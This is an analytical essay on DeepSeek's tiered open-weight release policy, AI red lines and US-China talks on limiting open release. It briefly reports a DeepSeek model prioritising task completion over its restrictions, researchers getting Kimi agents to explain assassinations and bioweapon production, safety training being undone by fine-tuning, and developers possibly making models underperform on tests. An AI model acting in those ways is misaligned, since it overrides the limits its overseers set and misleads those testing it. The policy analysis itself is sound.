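| Anthropic | Reaching a defined capability threshold | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes the threshold without equivalent ones, but must acknowledge the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | Reaching a "critical capability level" | Adoption may depend on whether other developers follow similar rules |

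The thresholds in the American frameworks do not depend on rivals' models. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for example, stays the same whatever other developers release, and OpenAI must announce any decision to relax its safeguards because of a competitor. DeepSeek's tiers loosen in response to rivals' releases without any decision by the company, and outsiders may not notice.

Relative tiers have a practical advantage. OpenAI has to work out in advance which abilities would be intolerable, which is difficult, and experts disagree about it. DeepSeek only has to run the same tests on its own model and on others, and anyone can download the strongest open-weight model for the comparison. Comparing a model with the best closed models is harder, because filters may hide what they can do. UK AISI and CAISI had those filters switched off, but DeepSeek presumably can't. It might then underestimate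 the closed models and put its own in too high a tier, which at least errs on the side of caution.

Outside organisations evaluate AI models in both the United States and China, but the developer decides whether to release them. Li Xiaojian, chief executive of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun, notes in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic use outside safety organisations to evaluate their models. Fangcun has assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found large improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, but also cases where the model prioritised finishing a task over following restrictions.

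DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess another model, V4-Pro-0813. Concordia published the results on 25 November, about three months after the date the model's name suggests. Concordia knows the red lines well because it helped write them, but an assessor commissioned by the developer is less independent than a government institute.

Li is right that open-weight models are easier for outsiders to examine than closed ones, but an outside check of an L3 model would have to happen before the weights are public to be useful. At that point, DeepSeek needs only its own record. It could close much of this gap by showing the red-line analysis to an independent body, even if it kept the details from the public.

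DeepSeek also has no record yet of acting on its policy, and it has not named a model that it will withhold. By contrast, 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Both steps delayed the companies in a close race. 刘 doubts more generally whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

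### What other developers did

Tencent released its Hy4 model with reduced offensive cyber abilities, and Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way before it published the weights. Z.ai carried out a security review before it published GLM-5.3. These measures affected actual releases, which DeepSeek's tiers have not yet done. But the companies did not tie them to a published threshold, so outsiders can't tell what result would have made any of them keep a model closed.

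Such a reduction helps more if the developer left attack techniques out of the training data, because a user then has to teach them to the model from the beginning. If the developer only trained the model not to use them, a modest amount of fine-tuning may bring them back.

Z.ai's review is harder to trust given GLM-5.3's later attacks on Firefox. Z.ai either missed this ability or knew about it and considered it acceptable. It may have considered it acceptable because attackers can build such exploits without AI, but then its limit for acceptable risk is higher than many security teams would like.

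Moonshot also reviewed its models after researchers got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Moonshot can use the findings to improve its own service and later models, but it can't change the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

### Localization, compliance or cover

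On paper, DeepSeek's policy is the clearest case of localization so far. DeepSeek now makes publication depend on a safety test of its own design. K3 did not qualify as localization in July because Moonshot had set no such condition. DeepSeek's policy accepts the core of the Western norm, that some weights are too dangerous to publish, but changes the terms so that openness remains the default.

The change is clearest in the burden of proof. DeepSeek must show that publishing an L3 model is safe, as the Western norm requires. It can publish an L1 model after an ordinary assessment, which is closer to the Chinese fairness argument that whoever wants a model withheld should justify it. DeepSeek also took its red lines from a Chinese framework rather than from OpenAI or Anthropic.

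These terms suit a company that trails the frontier. As long as DeepSeek does, most of its models will probably be L1 or L2, and the strictest rule would barely constrain it. The first serious test is likely to come at L2, if DeepSeek trains the strongest open-weight model in some risk area and the committee has to decide whether to publish it.

The timing suggests that developers were also preparing for regulation. DeepSeek's policy came seven weeks after the ministries proposed Announcement 48. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Ukrainian news site Delo.ua in *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак*, the company described its rules as precautionary commitments until regulation settles and said it would revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop.

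Compliance explains the weakened cyber abilities better than it explains the tiers. A developer that removes offensive skills from a model has less reason to fear the proposed ban on exporting attack tools. But the ministries' thresholds for large models are based on size, computing power and global rank, so a company could satisfy them without testing for manipulation or loss of control.

DeepSeek's list of risks fits European rules much more closely. The 2025 code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act names cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks. DeepSeek lists almost exactly the same four areas and also calls them systemic risks. Under the code, companies should also publish a summary of their safety framework where this is needed to reduce such risks. The largest Chinese training runs exceed the computing threshold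 above which the Act presumes systemic risk, so DeepSeek could have had European regulators in mind at least as much as Beijing. The resemblance doesn't prove this, because the Shanghai framework covers similar risks.

DeepSeek could also use a policy like this to disguise a commercial decision. Because it approves online services separately, it could sell access to an L3 model and cite safety as the reason for withholding the weights. Inc. Russia, a business news site, observes that business customers would then depend more on DeepSeek's cloud, although they could turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. Outsiders would not see the internal record, so they could not tell whether DeepSeek withheld the weights for safety or for profit.

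However, a company can close a model without a safety policy, as Alibaba did with its newest flagship. This would be more awkward for DeepSeek because Liang has promised to stay open. DeepSeek therefore has more use for a respectable reason than Alibaba does, but its reputation would also suffer more if people stopped believing that reason.

Localization best fits DeepSeek's text, and regulation likely explains the timing. Tencent and Moonshot changed their models without publishing a rule, so preparation for the export ban is the simpler explanation for them. It can't be ruled out that any of the three is using safety as cover for commercial motives, though the evidence for this would differ in each case. DeepSeek would look more sincere if it withheld the weights of a model that earned it little money, or if it also kept a dangerous model off its paid service, and less sincere if the first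 model it found to have an insufficient safety margin was the one customers most wanted to host themselves.

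## Red lines that depend on controlling who can download a model

DeepSeek's policy binds only DeepSeek, which can rewrite it. Campaigners for AI red lines want limits that governments agree on and enforce. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to reach such an agreement by the end of 2026. Its organisers offer examples of red lines but leave the choice to governments. Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed five red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

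### Which red lines an open release breaks

Some of these proposals forbid building a certain kind of system. One of the Global Call's examples is a ban on developing AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. Other proposals forbid a use, such as letting an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others allow a dangerous system to exist but restrict who can get it. The Global Call's example for cyberattacks would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

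| Red line | What it forbids | Who has to comply | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised self-replication | Building the system | Developers that train large models | Spreads a system that already crossed the line in training |
| No AI control of nuclear launch | A use | Nuclear-armed governments | None directly |
| No uncontrolled release of attack agents | Release | Everyone who holds the weights | Breaks the line at once |

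The nuclear red line does not depend on who can download a model, because only a few governments have nuclear weapons and each can keep a human in charge of them. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Keeping every model closed would not fix these serious weaknesses.

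Limits on use are harder to enforce when millions of private users have to comply. The Global Call also suggests a ban on AI that deceives people into thinking they are talking to a human. A company that hosts a model can enforce this ban for all its customers, but only the police and the courts can enforce it against someone running a downloaded copy. Open weights weaken such a ban but don't make it unenforceable, because fraud still leaves victims and a money trail.

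A ban on building a system applies before a model is released. If no laboratory trains a self-replicating AI, there is none to download. But users might be able to train a permitted model further until it crosses the red line, so a regulator would have to set the limit low enough to allow for the capabilities they can add.

An open release makes the cyber red line impossible to enforce, because OpenAI can keep Astra's most advanced attack skills from most customers only while it controls every copy. The line was originally stricter. The scientists in Beijing said that no AI system should be *able* to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, which, read literally, forbids building one. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level describes a similar ability, and OpenAI built Astra anyway and then restricted access. Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos Preview. In practice,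 the two companies turned a limit on building into a limit on release. A Chinese official could fairly object that American companies broke the limit on building before anyone in China could break the looser limit on release.

### One release is enough

A red line that depends on controlling who can download a model fails as soon as one developer publishes the weights of a model that crosses it, however careful the others are. Suppose *n* developers can train such a model, and each independently has probability *p* of publishing the weights within a year. The probability that none of them publishes, so that the line holds for the year, is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

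*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of publishing, the line holds only if none does, which has a probability of 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48 per cent. The line would be slightly more likely to fail than to hold, even though each company would very probably not publish. The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it.

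| Each developer's chance of publishing | 3 developers | 7 developers | 14 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 87% | 75% |
| 10% | 73% | 48% | 23% |
| 20% | 51% | 21% | 4% |

The formula assumes that all developers are equally likely to publish, which they aren't. If six developers each have a 2 per cent chance of publishing and the seventh has a 50 per cent chance, the line holds 44 per cent of the time, and making the six more careful would hardly help. The seventh need not be reckless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that when any member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the member who most underestimates the danger tends to decide for everyone.

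The assumption that developers decide independently is even less realistic, since all seven answer to the same ministries. Suppose officials make a single decision for all of them, with a 10 per cent chance of letting everyone publish and a 90 per cent chance of letting no one publish. Each company is still 10 per cent likely to publish, but the line now holds 90 per cent of the time instead of 48 per cent. A shared rule can therefore help a great deal without making any company more cautious on average, but one official mistake would apply to every developer.

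Imitation among developers can make the line more or less likely to hold. A developer that expects a rival to publish anyway may conclude that holding back would lose customers and protect nobody. DeepSeek's relative tiers invite this kind of imitation. If it raised each company's chance of publishing to 20 per cent, the line would hold only 21 per cent of the time. Visible restraint could lower the chance to 2 per cent, and the line would then hold 87 per cent of the time. Releases after the first don't change the formula's result, but they still give attackers more and cheaper models to choose from.

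The number of parties able to publish such a model, *n*, also changes. When OpenAI classified Astra, hardly any other company could have published its equal, but *n* will grow as others catch up. It includes Western developers and anyone who steals a closed model's weights and posts them online. If a line has a 48 per cent chance of holding each year, its chance of holding for three years is only 11 per cent. But it may not need to hold that long if defenders use the time to repair the software that the model could attack.

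### When an open-weight model could match Astra

OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical cyber level on 1 September 2026. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models matched earlier, weaker models after four to seven months. If that lag also applies to Astra, and a developer that trains a comparable model publishes its weights, the open-weight model will appear between the start of January and the start of April 2027.

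Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the same arithmetic predicts that an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, reported at the end of October, suggest that open-weight models were becoming dangerous by then. But the attacks do not show that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, so it is hard to say whether the prediction was right.

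An open-weight model that matches Astra will probably take longer to appear than matches for earlier models did. Astra may be a larger step than any that open-weight developers have matched before. US rules of 16 November also make it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Tencent and Moonshot have started to weaken their models' attack skills before release, and DeepSeek now requires a safety analysis for its strongest models. These safety measures delay publication but not training, so a Chinese laboratory could have a model as strong as Astra for months before anyone else could download it.

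There are also reasons to expect a shorter lag. Rivals know that such a model is possible, and users can improve an open-weight model's attack skills after its release. Chinese models are also closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking, and general ability may carry over. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Xiao Lei, the secretary of Z.ai's board, expects Chinese models to break through within 24 months and perhaps overtake foreign ones, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026). He also expects China to stick with open-source models to gain influence. Z.ai is a listed company and has an interest in saying so, but his forecast shows that it is not preparing investors for a retreat from openness.

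#### Distillation

American companies and officials say Chinese developers also shorten the lag by distilling American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House later accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. CNAS treats distillation as part of the Communist Party's search for advantage in AI.

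If the accusations are right, rivals can copy some of a closed model's ability through ordinary use, and withholding the weights delays them less than it seems to. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures without its logs, and the figures don't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude. Taboga considers the effectiveness and cost of distillation unresolved. Astra's most advanced cyber functions should be harder to copy, because OpenAI gives few customers access to them and a rival can't easily train on answers it never receives.

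### Ways to keep a release-dependent line

#### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Building guardrails into the model requires only the developer's cooperation. In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, tells Gardels that he wants developers to fine-tune guardrails into open-source models so that "evil people" cannot remove them. Developers don't know how to do this reliably. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often didn't detect the change.

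Filtering the training data is more promising, at least in biology, and outsiders can test it by trying to train the removed ability back in. A useful standard would specify how much retraining the model must withstand, because an attacker with enough data and computing power can restore almost any removed ability. Filtering is less practical for hacking, because a model that can't find flaws in code is also less useful to programmers and defenders, and a developer that filters thoroughly loses customers.

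#### Delaying release and letting defenders go first

A developer can host a model for some months, give defenders early access, and then publish the weights. Moonshot unintentionally did a short version of this when it published K3's weights ten days after launching the model. That was enough time for UK AISI and CAISI to make a preliminary assessment, but not for defenders to repair much software.

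Anyone can verify the date of a release, but verifying that defenders have used the delay is much harder. Published repairs can also help attackers, as in the Firefox case. A delay therefore has to last until the repairs reach most machines, which could take days for a browser and much longer for hospital equipment. It fails if another developer publishes a similar model first. It also fails, less visibly, if the chosen defenders are all in rich countries.

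#### Controlling hosting and compute

Most people who use a model as large as K3 rent it from a hosting company, so governments have some control even after the weights are published. Officials could require these companies to check customers' identities, filter dangerous requests and keep records for inspectors to audit. CNAS makes a milder proposal that the US Department of Commerce set best practices for testing models from untrusted developers on cloud services.

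Hosting companies in every country with enough chips would have to cooperate, since a customer refused by an American host can try one elsewhere. Criminals can also rent ordinary servers under false names and run the weights themselves. The control weakens further as developers fit more ability into smaller models and as chips improve. It is most useful for the largest models in their first year or two, when the added risk is greatest.

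Washington has concentrated on chips for training. Members of Congress want to use this year's defence bill to increase oversight of chip exports to China, track licensed chips and stop Chinese companies from renting restricted ones through cloud services, according to UA.News' *《南华早报》：中国将与美国国会两党接触* (2026). Such measures might lengthen China's lag, but they don't affect weights that are already public. They also make Beijing less willing to cooperate on anything else. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rules.

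#### Banning Chinese models

The United States could ban Chinese models without anyone else's consent, and the administration has considered doing so. CNAS, which makes the fullest case for concern, argues that China's government can use the models directly, and that their spread abroad creates dependence and security holes even "when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". It also wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. But its six recommendations do not include a ban. They focus on testing and warning, including a public risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments, each weeks or months after the model came out.

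Some of the alarm goes beyond the evidence. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, said that GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, but CAISI's tests put it several months behind.

The best argument for a ban on Chinese weights is that it would protect American users from hidden flaws, political bias and dependence on a foreign supplier. It would not protect them from attackers, who can download the same weights anywhere and have no reason to obey the ban. Officials could check what government agencies and large companies use, but not what individuals run at home. They might also miss Chinese weights released under another name, such as those inside Rakuten's model. A ban would also take a useful tool from defenders such as Hugging Face.

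Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later Baidu's chief scientist, worries about the effect abroad. He told an audience in Los Angeles that the temporary American cut-off of Anthropic's Fable 5 had made many governments look to open weights, because nobody can take them away. A US ban on Chinese models would not stop these governments from using them, but it might confirm their suspicion that Washington treats access to AI as a weapon, and so make Chinese weights more attractive to them.

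#### Limiting what developers train

A limit on training would prevent a dangerous model from being built, so it would also protect against theft and against a laboratory losing control of its own system. Every country with large data centres would have to cooperate. Inspectors could partly verify compliance, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The largest Chinese runs fall well short of China's own proposed computing threshold, and a limit low enough to constrain them would also stop a great deal of harmless work. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as developers learned to train more capable models with less computing.

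Such a limit would also bind OpenAI and Anthropic. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* that the two companies' chief executives called for more caution on 30 November, and that Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong soon rejected the idea of slowing down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters more than anything else, but he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. There may be room for agreement on loss of control, but much less on a general limit to model capabilities.

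Schmidt proposes a weaker measure, a "no-surprise rule", under which each side would tell the other before training something entirely new. This would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. If the rule applied to releases instead, it would at least give the other government time to warn its hospitals and banks before the weights came out.

#### Agreeing on a ceiling for open release

Washington and Beijing could agree on a level of ability above which neither lets its developers publish weights. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) describes open-weight models as an unusually promising subject for cooperation, partly because researchers anywhere can inspect published weights, whereas with closed models each side has to trust the other or negotiate access. Both governments could easily detect a breach, but they couldn't reverse it, so the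 agreement would need tests before release, run by people both governments trust. The joint British and American test of K3 shows that foreign institutes can examine a Chinese model through its hosted service before its weights are published.

The ceiling would have to be absolute, such as a ban on publishing any model that can attack well-protected systems without human help. A relative rule like DeepSeek's would loosen each time someone else published a stronger model. The two governments would still have to agree on the tests, and a developer could try to make a model perform badly on them. France and other countries with capable developers would also have to join eventually, or the weakest-link problem would return.

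China may be better placed than the United States to enforce a ceiling. Chinese officials could refuse licences under the draft export rules. The American government exempts open-weight models even from voluntary reviews, and a compulsory ceiling might face a free-speech challenge there.

The main obstacle is that a ceiling would barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't publish such weights anyway, while Chinese developers would lose one of their main ways to compete. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) predicts that limits on foreign downloads would make Chinese models less popular around the world. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously better access to chips. But more chips would help Chinese developers reach the ceiling sooner, so Washington would have to trust the agreement before granting that access.

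### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have found it hard even to discuss limits on capability. Four participants in talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese "naturally" see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

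Mythos Preview made both governments more willing to talk. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting hold of "these models". That goal bears on open weights, because a criminal group can get a published model without stealing anything. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese government says "AI", and neither quoted passage mentions open weights.

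The United States and China have not yet settled how their incident channel would work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The experts VOA interviewed gave examples of incidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or accidentally shutting down a hospital. A channel for such cases would be valuable, but the governments would use it to warn each other about a published model only after someone had misused it.

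Pre-release testing is more relevant to open weights. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In an opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries used similar tests, they would have a common scale for setting a limit later, and neither would have to accept one now.

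He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent led the first round in September, and the next was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). No results seem to have become public by early December. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks. Their fourth meeting of the year was due in December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

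A binding ceiling still looks unlikely in the near future. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that the US-China relationship can bear. In November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, Yicai reported on 16 November. An agreement between two governments about what everyone else may download could attract the same criticism.

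### What poorer countries could get in return

A ceiling would stop countries that had no part in negotiating it from owning and altering the strongest models, although they could still use smaller ones. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a precedent for compensating countries for such restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, help with using it, and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

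The simplest offer for AI is subsidised access to hosted models. Suppose a health ministry wants to translate a million patient letters, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At the prices Taboga lists, this would cost about 18,000 dollars with K3 and 60,000 with Claude Fable 5. The real bill would be higher, because providers also charge for reasoning that the user may never read, but still far below the cost of running the largest models on its own hardware. Rich countries could pay for a lot of such work without publishing any weights.

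After the Fable 5 cut-off, few governments would rely on that offer without a guarantee. States that depend on imported nuclear fuel have also feared losing their supply, so the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a country can buy if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons. Several neutral data centres could provide a similar guarantee for AI by hosting frontier models under an agreement that neither Washington nor Beijing could suspend alone. Developers would have to trust these centres to protect the weights from theft, which may be the hardest part to negotiate.

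Security help matters at least as much, since countries with few specialists are most at risk if the ceiling fails. Their software maintainers and hospitals could get early access to defensive tools, and money and staff to install security fixes. Training and shared computing power would also help poorer countries build their own AI. China has already promised some training, but without requiring anyone to accept a ceiling.

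The comparison with the treaty fails in several ways. A nuclear weapon needs scarce material that inspectors can count, but anyone can copy weights at almost no cost. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The treaty has survived because a bomb in one country doesn't give one to every other, whereas a single open release gives the model to everyone.

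Poorer countries would also bargain from a different position than the states that gave up nuclear weapons. Many of those states could have built the weapons, so other states had reason to offer them something in return for a promise not to. Zambia and the Maldives cannot train a model like Astra, and the companies that can are mostly American and Chinese, so poorer countries could not offer their own restraint in exchange for benefits. They could still refuse to regulate hosting companies on their territory, or support whichever power offered them weights. China would then lose some of its appeal to them if it agreed to a ceiling, unless the ceiling came with benefits that China could present as its own achievement.

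The nuclear bargain also left lasting resentment, because the nuclear powers kept their weapons and many other states felt they got too little in return. A ceiling on weights could avoid some of this resentment by expiring. Developers could publish a model once defenders had repaired the flaws it exploits, or once a fixed period had passed without new evidence of danger. Poorer countries would then still get the weights, but later. This seems realistic for cyberattacks, because software can be repaired. It is much less realistic for a model that helps people make a pathogen, since a vaccine may take years and would reach some countries last.
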